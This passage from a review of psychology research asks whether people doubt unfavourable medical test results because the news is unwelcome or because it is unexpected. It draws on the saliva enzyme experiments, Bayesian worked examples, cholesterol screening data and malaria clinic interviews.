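Participants in the saliva experiments who got bad news may have watched the strip for longer because they did not understand it. A strip that stays the same colour can mean that the test is finished, that it needs more time or that it has failed. Healthy people who believe that green means "no deficiency" expect the strip to turn green, so when it doesn't, they have some reason to suspect a fault. Healthy people who believe that green means "deficiency" expect no change, so the same strip looks normal to them. A strip that always changed, to one colour for a deficiency and to another for its absence, would remove this problem.

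This kind of confusion occurs with real tests. *From disgusting and complicated to simple and brilliant* reports interviews with people who had used, or refused to use, a Covid test that involved gargling at home and posting the sample. Those who tested positive generally trusted the result. Their doubts arose because they did not understand the laboratory's use of two methods on the same sample, and had expected a confirmatory test on a new one. A researcher who counted only requests for a second test could easily have mistaken this confusion for denial.

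The interviews also show how people can judge a result by their expectations, without much thought. One 63-year-old woman explained that the result was right because she felt fine. Her result was both welcome and expected, so it is impossible to say which reassured her. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* raises the same difficulty about second opinions. People are more likely to seek one after a bad diagnosis than after good news, but dire diagnoses also tend to be rare, so a patient may think the doctor has probably made a mistake.

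Research on arguments outside medicine has not settled whether people scrutinise a claim more because they don't want it to be true or because they don't believe it. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people take arguments at face value if they fit their existing beliefs and scrutinise those that do not. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave participants arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. The participants thought up objections to arguments against their own position and accepted supporting arguments uncritically. A person who favours gun control usually wants the arguments for it to be sound and also believes that they are, so either could explain the extra scrutiny. In medical testing, the two can be separated, at least in principle, because some people expect bad news without wanting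 it. Ditto and colleagues used this in 2003 by varying how much participants expected their results.

The consequences of a mistake could also make people check more. The most dangerous error is to miss an illness, and only people with favourable results can make it. If participants had worried about this error alone, those with good news should have watched the strip for longer than those with bad news. But they also had much less reason to think their result was wrong.

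Suppose a person starts with a 1 in 15 chance of having the deficiency and the strip is right nine times in ten. After a favourable result, the chance falls to about 0.8%, and an unfavourable second result would only return it to 1 in 15. After an unfavourable first result, the chance rises to about 39%. A second unfavourable result would raise it to about 85%, and a favourable one would bring it back down to 1 in 15. A second test after an unfavourable result could therefore determine whether the person sees a doctor or forgets the matter, so even someone with no feelings about the result would have a good reason to take it.

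*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) makes the point more generally with a mathematical model. In the model, a person updates beliefs correctly, but processing the second part of a piece of information takes time or effort. The person never looks at the second part if it takes too much time or effort, and always looks if it takes very little. In between, the person looks only when the first part contradicts what they already believed. To an observer who ignores the time or effort involved, this looks like bias against unwelcome information, although the person in the model has no preference about what is true.

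Rechecking a paper strip probably falls in this intermediate range, since it takes a minute or so and a little more saliva. But the model applies equally to good and bad news, so people who were already fairly sure they had the deficiency should recheck a favourable result as readily as healthy students recheck an unfavourable one.

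## The view that doubting bad results can be reasonable

Even someone who did not care how a medical test turned out would often have reason to trust an unfavourable result less than a favourable one. Most people who take a screening test do not have the condition, so an unfavourable result contradicts what was probably true before the test. The expectation view starts from this fact. In its strongest form, it holds that participants in the saliva experiments doubted unfavourable results more because those results were more likely to be wrong, given what the participants knew.

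### How often each kind of result is wrong

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 20% of people have TAA deficiency, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the deficiency, and 180 of them get an unfavourable result. Of the 800 healthy people, 80 also get an unfavourable result. So 80 of the 260 unfavourable results (31%) are wrong, compared with only 20 of the 740 favourable results (3%).

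The test is wrong equally often for healthy and ill people. Unfavourable results are less trustworthy only because healthy people outnumber ill people four to one, so most of the test's mistakes are unfavourable results.

The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of having the deficiency are 1 to 4. A person who has it is nine times as likely to get an unfavourable result as a person who does not (90% against 10%), so an unfavourable result multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance of having the deficiency.

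A calm participant who had to say how likely the result was to be correct should therefore answer 69% after bad news and 97% after good news. Researchers measure perceived test accuracy with much the same question, so they could find a gap of 28 points among people who had reasoned perfectly. The gap depends on the base rate, as these figures for the same test show:

| Share of people with the condition | Unfavourable results that are wrong | Favourable results that are wrong |
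|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 3% | 31% |

When half of those tested have the condition, a calm person should trust both results equally. When 80% have it, as might happen in a clinic that sees only people with typical symptoms, the same person should doubt favourable results more than unfavourable ones.

A person's estimate, before a test, of their chance of having a disease can also differ from the base rate. It should be higher than average if the disease runs in their family and lower if it doesn't. A 20-year-old student who feels well might reasonably start at 5%, even after hearing that one adult in five has the deficiency. For that student, an unfavourable result is more likely to be wrong than right.

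It is less certain that people reason this way. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, review a large body of research on base rates and conclude that people take them into account, but not enough. A person who ignored the base rate completely would give both results in the example a 90% chance of being correct. Real participants probably fall between this person and the perfect reasoner, so reasonable doubt should produce a gap of less than 28 points in their ratings.

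### How a surprising result lowers trust in the tester

The example assumes that people know how often the test makes mistakes. Usually they don't, and they learn the result from someone else, so they also have to decide how much to trust the source. Hahn and Harris argue that a surprising report should make the listener somewhat more inclined to believe the claim and somewhat less inclined to trust whoever made it.

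Suppose a tester is reliable with probability 0.8. A reliable tester always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one reports "ill" or "well" with equal probability. If 20% of people are ill, the probability that the tester is reliable and reports "ill" is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the probability that the tester is unreliable and reports "ill" is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. A report of "ill" therefore lowers the probability that the tester is reliable from 0.8 to 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62. A report of "well" raises it to 0.64/0.74, or about 0.86.

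This matters for how researchers word their questions. If people know a test's error rates, a surprising result should make them doubt that result but not the test in general. If they are unsure how good the test is, the result should also change their opinion of the test. In the example, a person who heard "ill" should expect the tester to be right about 81% of other people, and a person who heard "well" should expect 93%. So a participant who gets bad news could call the whole procedure less accurate without being defensive.

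The source of a second opinion also matters. A report of "ill" from this tester leaves a 69% chance of illness, as in the first example. If the same tester repeats the test and reports "ill" again, the chance rises only to 81%, because an unreliable tester may have guessed the same way twice. If the second report of "ill" comes from an independent test that is equally accurate, the chance rises to 95%. A patient therefore has a good reason to ask for a test at a different laboratory instead of a repeat at the same one.

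Hahn and Harris cite some evidence (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) that people judge how reliable a source is by how expected its message was. They use this idea to reinterpret a well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and ended up with more extreme views. Many psychologists regard this as plainly irrational, since evenly mixed evidence should not strengthen a belief. But if each side had reason to trust the study that surprised it less, the evidence was not evenly mixed from its point of view.

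Judging sources by existing beliefs can trap some people in error and still serve a population fairly well. In 2013, Olsson simulated a population whose members learned both from the world and from one another, and adjusted their trust in each other according to what they heard. Some members ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most reached the truth. The outcome probably depends on how much the members can learn for themselves.

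### When a second test is worth its cost

Whether to recheck a result depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Hahn and Harris make this point with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates people's ability to distinguish two possibilities from their decision criterion, which is how much evidence they require before acting. If doctors require less evidence before acting on a mammogram, they will find more cancers and cause more needless interventions. The best criterion depends on how common the disease is and how good or bad each outcome would be. People who require more evidence for bad news than for good news are therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

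Suppose someone must decide whether to start treatment, with the same 20% base rate and 90% accurate test, and that treating a healthy person and leaving an ill person untreated each do 100 units of harm. After one unfavourable result, treatment is the better choice, but there is a 31% chance that it is unnecessary, so the expected harm is 31 units. A second, independent test would reduce the expected harm to 10 units if the person accepted treatment only after another unfavourable result. The second test is therefore worth taking if its expense, delay and worry amount to less than 21 units of harm.

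After a good first result, the same person has no reason to test again, because a bad second result would only bring the chance of illness back to 20%, which is too low to justify treatment.

The advice reverses if a missed illness is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Suppose a missed illness does 1,000 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment still does 100. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of illness is above about 9%. Rechecking an unfavourable result is pointless, because even a favourable second result would leave a 20% chance of illness, and the person should still accept treatment. But an unfavourable second result after a favourable one would raise the chance of illness from 3% to 20%, which is enough to justify treatment. Rechecking a favourable result reduces the expected harm from 27 units to 12.

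In this example, a calm person rechecks bad news if a missed illness is less than four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and rechecks good news if it is more than four times as bad.

This weakens the case that participants in the saliva experiments were simply being sensible. Anyone who thought that early treatment could prevent pancreatic disease should have worried more about a missed deficiency than a false alarm. But a false alarm also causes worry, which a second test could quickly relieve. Hahn and Harris note that researchers rarely ask participants what they believe about base rates, drawbacks and benefits. Without those answers, it is hard to say how much rechecking was too much.

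### Why participants may disbelieve the experimenter

All these calculations also assume that people believe the figures they hear. In 2004, McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle argued in *Explaining Purportedly Irrational Behavior by Modeling Skepticism in Task Parameters* that participants in psychology experiments often have good reason to doubt them, since many have learned about famous experiments that relied on deception. If a participant doubts a figure, an answer that differs from what the figure implies is not necessarily an error.

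McKenzie and colleagues tested this idea with a task unrelated to health. They flashed a letter and a number on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and students rated how confident they were that they had seen a B and how confident they were that they had seen a 6. In a second round, the experimenter truthfully told them that each display would contain either the B or the 6, but not both. This should change their confidence. Suppose a student is 80% sure of the B and 40% sure of the 6. The chance of a B without a 6 is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the chance of a 6 without a B is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. If exactly one is present, the student should be 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%, sure of the B.

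Students generally changed their confidence by less than this. They had all confirmed aloud that they understood the instruction, yet 38 of the 98 students in the analysis later reported at least some doubt about whether it was true. McKenzie and colleagues used each student's answers to estimate how much the student trusted the instruction, on a scale where 0.5 meant giving it no weight and 1 meant believing it completely. The estimates averaged about 0.93 for students who said they had believed it and 0.79 for those who had doubts.

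Some students might have claimed to have doubts because they realised their answers had ignored the instruction. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues therefore randomly assigned students to hear, again truthfully, that the instruction held for every display or for only 80% of them. The estimates averaged 0.81 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. This supports the method, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they varied how often the instruction held, not how trustworthy the experimenter seemed.

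They also give a formula for people who only partly believe a base rate. Someone who gives equal weight to a stated base rate of 20% and to even chances should start from 35%. With the 90% accurate test, an unfavourable result would then be wrong 17% of the time and a favourable one 6% of the time, so distrust would bring the two error rates closer together. But a healthy student who distrusts the stated figure may rely instead on a belief in his or her own good health. If the student thinks the chance is 5%, weighting that equally with the stated 20% gives 12.5%, and an unfavourable result would be wrong 44% of the time.

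Existing distrust alone cannot explain why people with unfavourable results doubt the test more, because random assignment should put about the same number of suspicious people in each group. The result itself has to make people more suspicious, as the "ill" report did in the tester example. That suspicion would be correct in the saliva experiments.

### What researchers need to show before they call doubt a bias

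Hahn and Harris set three conditions for calling a way of forming beliefs biased in a sense that bears on human rationality. Its errors must lean in one direction on average, they must do so across a wide range of cases, and they must reduce accuracy, meaning that some other method people could use would be more accurate.

By this standard, treating good and bad news alike can be a mistake. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability of illness and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), so lower scores are better. In the example with a 20% base rate, a person who gives every result a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.090 on average. A person who trusts bad news much less, giving unfavourable results 69% and favourable results 97%, scores 0.075.

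The basic saliva experiment does not meet the three conditions. It uses one low base rate, so it cannot show whether people would doubt good news if that were the surprising result. It also has no true answer for participants to get wrong, since nobody has the deficiency. The experiment does show that results affect ratings, but Hahn and Harris would say this is not enough to show that participants are irrational.

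Hahn and Harris also point to similar behaviour where people have nothing at stake. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers drew coloured chips from one of two bags, and participants judged which bag it was. After seeing evidence for one bag and then equal evidence for the other, participants did not always return to their starting point. Later writers cited this as a case of motivated reasoning. Hahn and Harris think it counts against motivational explanations, because it is hard to imagine anyone caring which bag the chips came from.

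Their most detailed criticism concerns studies in which people seem to update their beliefs more for good news than for bad news. In experiments by Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) and later ones by Sharot's group, participants estimate their own chance of suffering a misfortune such as cancer. They then see the rate among people in similar circumstances and estimate again. Typically, they change their estimates more if the rate is lower than their first estimate than if it is higher.

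Hahn and Harris object that the researchers decide whether the figure is good or bad news by comparing it with participants' estimates of their own risk. The figure is an average, so it should be compared with what participants thought the average was, which the researchers did not ask. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a disease, but puts her own chance at 25% because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true average is 30%. This is good news, and if she combines it correctly with her family history, her estimate should fall to about 18%. But the researchers would classify it as bad news because 30% is higher than her first estimate of 25%, so she would seem to have responded to bad news by becoming more optimistic.

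Asking people about the average would not fully solve the problem. If the woman had thought the average was 20%, she would have put her own chance at about 11%, and learning the true figure would have raised her estimate to 18%. She would have been wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases, but the good news changes her estimate by 7.4 points and the bad news by 6.5. For people with a family history, bad news changes the estimate more than good news does. But when a misfortune is uncommon, more people have reassuring information about themselves than worrying information. Hahn and Harris report simulations in which perfectly rational people appeared to favour good news when they were classified the way Sharot's group classified its participants.

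This is a strong objection to the method, though it does not show that real participants were rational. Hahn and Harris also mention 2011 experiments by Eil and Rao, on beliefs about attractiveness and intelligence, and by Mobius and colleagues, on beliefs about intelligence. Both teams compared how far people changed their beliefs with what Bayes' rule required, and still found that people responded more to good news. The evidence that people favor good news is therefore better for their opinions of themselves than for their risk of disease.

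### A model in which people choose what to believe

Most mathematical models of belief leave out what people want, while most theories of motivated reasoning are purely verbal, which makes the two hard to compare. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, tries to correct this with a model that has two unconscious stages. The person first uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possibility is, then weighs up the value of accepting each one, both if it is true and if it is false. The person consciously believes whichever possibility has the higher expected value. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists. Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs in this way.

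Rigoli's main example is climate change, but the model is easy to apply to a medical test. Suppose the first stage gives a 69% chance of illness after an unfavourable result. Being right is worth 5 units and being wrong is worth nothing. Believing "I am ill" then has an expected value of about 3.5, against 1.5 for "I am well", so the person accepts the result. Now suppose that wrongly believing "I am well" is worth 3 units because it is comforting. The expected value of "I am well" rises to about 3.6, and the person rejects the result even though they have unconsciously judged that it is probably right.

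In this model, wishing to be healthy has no effect by itself. Being healthy is worth the same whatever a person believes, so it adds equally to the value of each belief. Only the benefits and harms of holding a belief matter. Rigoli also assumes values have an upper limit, so even an enormous reward would not make someone believe something clearly unrealistic. A strong wish to be accurate reduces the influence of comfort, because it raises the value of being right whichever belief is true.

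Rigoli compares this with a simpler model in which people give a higher starting probability to whatever they want to be true, then apply Bayes' rule as usual. The simpler model predicts general optimism, but according to the reviews Rigoli cites, some studies find optimism, others find pessimism and others find neither. Fewer studies have tested whether people adjust their estimates when an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other, but they more consistently find that people do. In a 2009 experiment by Harris, Corner and Hahn, participants estimated the chance that a child would pick a deadly apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could respond to their estimate by putting up a fence than if he could do nothing.

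Rigoli regards such results as possibly the best evidence that motives affect beliefs. But participants may have given the father a higher number because it was the safer advice, without believing it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the saliva experiments. Rigoli expects people to overestimate their risk of cancer because wrongly dismissing it is far worse than wrongly fearing it. By that reasoning, people should accept a frightening test result too readily. The model can explain why they reject it only if comfort matters more to them than danger, so a researcher who did not measure these values could use the model to explain either outcome.

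The paper reports simulations and a review of earlier studies, but no new experiment. Rigoli accepts that the model is flexible enough to resemble a "just so" story, and that a simpler model using only Bayes' rule would be preferable if it could explain the evidence. Rigoli concludes that the two-stage model is broadly consistent with what psychologists have found, but leaves open whether motives are needed to explain those findings.

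### Whether a wish can shape the starting belief

Kunda conceded in 1990 that the early findings with the enzyme test might come from students' existing belief that they are healthier than average. But this doesn't explain why they hold that belief. If they hold it partly because they want it to be true, that wish influences their doubt about a bad result, even if they then apply Bayes' rule perfectly.

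Some evidence suggests that wishes can influence beliefs of this kind. In a 1989 study, Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history quiz with or against a man who had just answered every sample question correctly. Participants who expected to play against him thought less of his ability than those who expected to play with him. They also thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck played a larger part in it. In effect, they had raised their estimate of the base rate of good scores, which made his score less impressive. Both groups had seen the same performance, and Klein and Kunda had assigned the roles at random, so differences in what participants already knew cannot easily explain the result.

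What people want to be true may also affect whether they use a base rate at all. In 1987, Ginossar and Trope gave participants a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says the car was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are. But participants who answered as the green car company's lawyer did consider this, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green if green cars were rare. Kunda notes that they may have thought harder about the problem in general. Still, the study suggests that a patient who responds to bad news by pointing out that the disease is rare could be reasoning correctly, but for a self-serving reason.

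Lench and Ditto also argued in 2008 that wishes directly affect expectations, because people assume by default that events they like are likely and events they dislike are unlikely. They gave participants pairs of good and bad events with the same stated base rate, and participants thought the good events were more likely to happen to them. Hahn and Harris reply that many of the pairs were opposites, such as getting cancer and not getting it, which can be equally common only if the true rate is 50%. About 40% of people get cancer in their lifetime, so participants who used what they knew about themselves should on average have thought they were more likely not to get it, whatever rate they had read.

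Hahn and Harris also question whether people are generally optimistic about their health. People tend to think they are less likely than others to suffer rare misfortunes but more likely to suffer common ones. A wish for a pleasant future should make them optimistic about both. This is a good argument against the idea that wishing makes people equally optimistic about everything. It is less effective against Kunda's view that people believe what they want only when they can find reasons for it, since it is easier to find reasons to expect to escape a rare disease than a common one.

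A good fit to Bayes' rule therefore cannot rule out a motive, because the rule takes the starting belief as given. Researchers can still find out whether the motive affects that belief or how people judge the result. If a wish affects only the starting belief, people who had the same expectations before the test should doubt surprising results equally, whether the news is good or bad. If they still doubt bad news more, and the test is equally good at detecting illness and health, something other than their expectations must have affected how they judged the result.

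## Whether results are doubted because they are unwelcome or because they are unexpected

Bad news about TAA deficiency was usually both unwelcome and unexpected, so researchers need to study people whose wishes and expectations differ, such as patients who expect a disease that runs in their family or who get good news after preparing for the worst. The three views predict these reactions:

| Result | Defence view | Quantity-of-processing view | Expectation view |
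|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, expected | Little doubt | Little thought, so little doubt | Little doubt |
| Favourable, unexpected | Little doubt | Little thought, so little doubt | Doubt |
| Unfavourable, expected | Doubt | More thought, so doubt if the test looks weak | Little doubt |
| Unfavourable, unexpected | Doubt | More thought, so doubt if the test looks weak | Doubt |

The two explanations differ most in what they predict for unexpected good news and expected bad news. Renner suspects that few people in the enzyme experiments received either kind of news, because participants usually assumed that they were healthy.

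### When both results have the same stated odds

In 2003, Ditto and colleagues tried to remove this difference in expectations. They filmed participants testing themselves and told them the same odds for a favourable result as for an unfavourable one. Those with bad results still took longer to accept them and rechecked them more often. The film is useful because it shows participants rechecking without anyone asking what they thought of the test, whereas a questionnaire about accuracy may give people doubts they would not otherwise have had.

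But participants with bad results found them less expected than participants with good results did, even though both groups had heard the same odds. Observers who judged another student's result had no stake in it, and they thought both outcomes equally likely. This suggests that participants expected good news partly because they wanted it. If so, the two explanations are compatible, because wanting a good result could make a bad one unexpected.

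The difference may also arise because people know things about their own health that an observer does not, such as how they feel and what illnesses their relatives have had. Suppose the stated chance of a deficiency is 50%, and a student has a clean medical history that is twice as common among people without the deficiency. By Bayes' rule, the student should put the chance at 33% before the test. If the test is 90% accurate, an unfavourable result would be wrong 18% of the time for this student, compared with 10% for a stranger about whom the observer knows nothing else. The student could therefore doubt the result more than the observer does without any wishful thinking.

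The ratings of how expected the result was may be unreliable, because people who already know a result and dislike it may call it surprising as another way of objecting to it. It is also unclear how much of the rechecking was caused by the difference in expectations. That difference might explain all of it, or people might have rechecked bad results even if they had fully expected them.

Giving the observers a stake would help with the first problem. If researchers paid an observer whenever a stranger turned out to be healthy, the observer would want good news but have no private information about the stranger. An observer who then thought a bad result less likely than the stated odds implied would probably be influenced by the money. In a similar quiz experiment by Klein and Kunda, participants who wanted a man to be a weak opponent thought less of his ability.

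### Cholesterol readings in Berlin

Renner's study of cholesterol screening avoids the problem of timing, because people rated their expected cholesterol level before the test. The scale ran from 1 (very low) through 4 (optimal) to 7 (very high), and anyone who chose 4 or less counted as expecting good news. A laboratory assistant then took blood from a finger and told them their exact reading. A reading of 200 milligrams per decilitre or less was classed as favourable. The analysis covers 590 people who attended two screenings six months apart.

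At the first screening, people who expected good news and got bad news gave the test's accuracy an average rating of 5.2, where 7 meant that an error was very unlikely. The other three groups averaged between 5.8 and 6.0 and did not differ reliably from one another. Even the first group's average was well above the middle of the scale, so most of its members probably thought the reading was more likely right than wrong.

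At this screening, people doubted a reading only if it was both unwelcome and unexpected, which fits neither the defence view nor the expectation view in its simple form. People who got the bad news they expected rated the test 5.9, almost the same as people who got the good news they expected, although under the defence view the bad news should have lowered their rating. People who got unexpected good news rated it 5.8, although under the expectation view the surprise should have made them suspicious.

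The size of the surprise may have differed between the groups. A person who expected a slightly raised level and got a reading of 195 was barely wrong and had little reason to suspect the machine. Renner divided people into those who expected good news and those who expected bad news, so the analysis does not show how far each reading was from what the person expected.

The size of the threat seems to have mattered less than the defence view implies. People with high readings (250 or more) felt more threatened than people with borderline readings, but rated the test as about equally accurate. This comparison is not conclusive, because people with very high cholesterol may have been more likely to know about it already.

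After the second screening, people could also compare the new reading with the first. The two readings agreed (both favourable or both unfavourable) for 479 people and disagreed for 111. When the readings agreed, people accepted the second as accurate, whether it was favourable or unfavourable and whether or not they had expected it.

When a reading contradicted an earlier one, people who got bad news doubted it, and whether they had expected it made no reliable difference. They rated the test 4.9 on average, compared with 5.8 among people whose bad news repeated an earlier bad reading. People who got good news they had not expected doubted it about as much as others doubted bad news. People who had expected good news accepted it despite the contradiction.

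At the second screening, the clearest evidence that people doubted results because they were unwelcome comes from those who correctly expected a reading that differed from their first. They accepted the second reading if it was good and doubted it if it was bad. Neither group was surprised, so surprise cannot easily explain the difference. But the group with bad second readings must have been very small. Renner's totals imply that only 35 people went from a good reading to a bad one, and probably no more than about 20 of them had expected to. People who went from bad to good might also have had an explanation, such as a better diet, but Renner found that accuracy ratings did not depend on whether people said they had changed what they ate.

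The same totals imply that about 80% of people with a good first reading and 82% of those with a bad one got the same result at the second screening six months later, so both readings predicted the second result about equally well. Yet people learned much more from good news than from bad. About nine in ten with a good first reading expected another good one, while only about six in ten with a bad first reading expected another bad one.

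This fits the idea from the 2003 experiment that wishes shape expectations, and it doesn't depend on how people felt about a result they had just received. But half of the people with a bad first reading said they had since changed their diet, compared with about a quarter of those with a good one, and a change of diet is a reason to expect improvement. Most of those who expected to improve were wrong, but they may have overestimated what a change of diet can do. Renner leaves both explanations open.

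### Why bad news and surprising news might both get a closer look

Renner explains the second screening with the cue-adaptive reasoning account, an extension of the quantity-of-processing view. On this account, bad news and unexpected news are both cues that something deserves attention. People have limited time to think, so it makes sense to spend it on information that may signal danger or show that they were mistaken. They give little scrutiny only to news that is both good and expected.

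As in the original view, closer attention makes people notice how good the evidence is, so they accept bad or surprising news if two readings agree and question it if the readings differ. People who receive the good news they expected hardly notice whether it agrees with the earlier reading. Renner found this pattern in the accuracy ratings at the second screening.

On this account, people also have a reason to be careful with good news. Someone who expects high cholesterol and gets a low reading might stop taking precautions, and could come to harm if the reading is wrong. Renner suggests that people may also want to avoid raising their hopes and then being disappointed by a later test. They may be this careful only when the matter is important and a mistake would have serious consequences.

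The results of the first screening are harder to explain. Unexpected good news and both kinds of bad news should all have received close attention, yet only unexpected bad news got lower ratings. People had no earlier reading to compare with, which could explain why most groups found nothing wrong, but not why people with unexpected bad news did. Two cues together might prompt more thought than one, or people might treat surprise as a flaw in the evidence when they dislike the result. It is unclear from Renner's account which is right. The study also used people's sensitivity to the earlier reading as a sign of attention, and did not measure how much they thought.

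People's ratings of the threat give the defence view some support. At both screenings, bad news seemed less threatening to people who had not expected it than to people who had. At the second screening, this held whether or not the two readings agreed. A supporter of the defence view could say that people found two matching measurements hard to dispute, so they accepted the number and played down the danger. Renner considers this explanation but points out that people also felt more threatened by a good reading that was unexpected and contradicted the first, which would be strange if they mainly wanted reassurance.

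Renner did not assign the readings at random. People who expected bad news may have had earlier tests or relatives with heart disease, and knowing this could affect how they judged a reading in ways the questionnaire did not capture. Also, only 604 of the 1,487 people who joined the first screening attended the second. Compared with those who dropped out, the people in the analysis were on average seven years older and had higher cholesterol, and more of them had received the bad news they expected. The two groups had rated the accuracy of the first test similarly, so the people who dropped out do not seem to have been the strongest doubters.

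### Random results for people with known expectations

*Experience-based health risk feedback and lack of reassurance* (2015) reports a later experiment that combined random results with a measure of expectations. At the University of Konstanz, 96 people, nearly all of them students, took a test for the fictitious Tucson Fatigue Syndrome. They first estimated their risk on a six-point scale. An experimenter in a white coat then attached electrodes to their wrists and a clip to one ear, and they watched their heart signals on a screen. They rested for a minute, introduced themselves to a video camera for five minutes and rested again. A computer then told each of them, at random, that their risk was clearly increased or clearly reduced.

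On a six-point scale of acceptance, people who received bad news averaged 3.37 and people who received good news averaged 4.52. People also accepted good news less if they had expected to be at high risk, and there was weaker evidence that they accepted bad news less if they had expected to be at low risk.

The gap between good and bad news is hard to explain by surprise alone, because it remained when the researchers took into account whether people had expected a low or a high risk. Bad news surprised those who expected a low risk and good news surprised those who expected a high one, so the effects of surprise should roughly cancel out. The experiment suggests that unwelcomeness and surprise both matter, but that unwelcomeness matters more.

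However, the two surprises may not have been equally large. Anyone who rated their risk at 4 or more out of 6 counted as expecting bad news, although a 4 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. These participants were young and described their health as very good, so some who chose a 4 may still have been surprised to hear that their risk was clearly increased.

The Berlin participants trusted expected bad news as much as good news, but the Konstanz students did not. This may be because people accept expected bad news only if they have solid reasons for expecting it. A middle-aged person who expects high cholesterol may have had a high reading before, while a student who expects to be at risk of an invented syndrome has no earlier result to go on and is only guessing. Renner also mentions the possibility that people are less defensive about things they can change. Dunning found in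 1995 that people reacted defensively to feedback about a fixed part of their personality and more even-handedly to feedback about a part they could change. People can do something about high cholesterol, and many of the Berlin participants said they had.

Gamp and Renner's two online experiments, with 187 and 565 people, are less informative about doubt than they first appear. Participants estimated their chance of developing a similar invented syndrome within ten years. Some were then told that their chance was 28%, the low-risk result. In the first experiment, those who had expected a higher figure then rated their risk at 4.20 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.62 among those who had expected a lower one. Gamp and Renner call this a lack of reassurance.

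But people who start with a higher estimate should usually end with a higher one, even if both groups trust the test equally. The group that looks reassured had also expected a risk below 28%, so the figure was bad news for them. Someone who had guessed 10%, for example, learned that the risk was nearly three times as high. These people may have rated their risk as low because they did not believe the figure.

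### Good news that people doubt

Cases in which people doubt a favourable result help test the defence view. In Cioffi's 1991 experiment on a hypothetical bacterial condition, participants doubted an unclear result pointing towards good health more than they doubted the other results. Renner nevertheless lists the experiment among those in which people accepted bad news less readily than good news.

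In *When Good-News Is Bad-News* (Cioffi, 1994), undergraduates received a hypothetical test result showing some level of cells linked either to having a disease or to being free of it. A moderate level of the cells linked to being disease-free gave them little confidence in their health and distressed them. Cioffi suggests that people looking for a disease do not know how to interpret evidence of health. They can recognise a sign of illness, but may see a moderate sign of health as a failure to find anything.

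In a second study, some students imagined that they were ill and others that they were recovering. "Ill" students who received a moderate sign of wellness and "recovering" students who received a moderate sign of illness were equally uncertain, and more uncertain than the other students. These two groups were also the most willing to consider a risky treatment. Their results contradicted their roles, and it did not matter whether the news was good or bad. This supports the view that people doubt results because they are unexpected. However, students who are only imagining an illness have little to fear from it, so their wishes may have had little chance to affect their judgements.

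Real patients can also distrust good news. In *How Do Patients and Health Workers Interact around Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Testing*, Altaras, Nuwa and colleagues (2016) observed 55 patients with fever at 12 small public clinics in rural western Uganda, then interviewed the patients or the adults who had brought them. The rapid tests had arrived about ten months earlier, and before that staff had long treated fever based on what patients told them. Slightly less than a third of the 38 patients who tested negative for malaria doubted the result, while hardly anyone who tested positive did. Patients who tested positive often said that the test had confirmed what they expected.

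The patients who doubted a negative result did so because they felt feverish and had what they took to be the signs of malaria, and many received no other explanation. Staff told 14 of the 38 that they did not have malaria without suggesting what else might be wrong, and gave five others no diagnosis at all. In many local languages the same word, *omuswijja*, can mean either fever or malaria, so a patient with an obvious fever could hear that he had none. Few patients objected openly. One woman told the interviewers that she did not trust the result but could not challenge trained health workers.

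These results were favourable because the patients did not have the disease, but they may still have been unwelcome. About half of all the patients had come expecting medicine for fever or malaria. Malaria is a familiar illness with a known treatment, and a person who is ill anyway may prefer it to an illness nobody can name. One mother, whose child had a high temperature, thought the treatment was wrong because the clinic had malaria drugs in stock but did not provide them. The Ugandan interviews count against the idea that people simply want to hear that they do not have a disease, but they don't show whether the doubters were surprised, disappointed or both.

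Unexpected good news has distressed patients in other clinics too. Renner describes a 1984 study in which patients having chemotherapy could become seriously distressed when their tumours shrank rapidly, because they had expected gradual progress. In a later study, relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease received a genetic test and an estimate of their lifetime risk. According to *Experience-based health risk feedback and lack of reassurance*, a third of those who remembered the result correctly still thought their risk was higher than the test had indicated.

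Some patients explain their doubts by saying that the result was unexpected. *That same stigma...that same hatred and negativity* reports interviews with people living with HIV. Of the 21 who had taken a Covid test, five did not trust their results. Two of those five, one who tested positive and one who tested negative, said the result conflicted with what they believed was happening to their health.

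People who choose to test themselves may trust bad news about as much as good news. In the survey *How do people respond to self-test results?*, 78.1% of the 411 people with a normal result had confidence in it, as did 81.4% of the 108 with an abnormal one. In each group, between 3% and 4% had no confidence. People often buy a test because they suspect a problem, so an abnormal result would surprise them less. But the respondents were recalling past tests, and a doctor may since have confirmed some of the results.

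### Where the wider dispute stands

Researchers who study reasoning about politics and science have the same difficulty. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call it an observational equivalence problem, meaning that two explanations predict the same data. They think that wishes and existing beliefs usually both contribute, and they warn against both assuming a motive that nobody has demonstrated and ignoring motives altogether.

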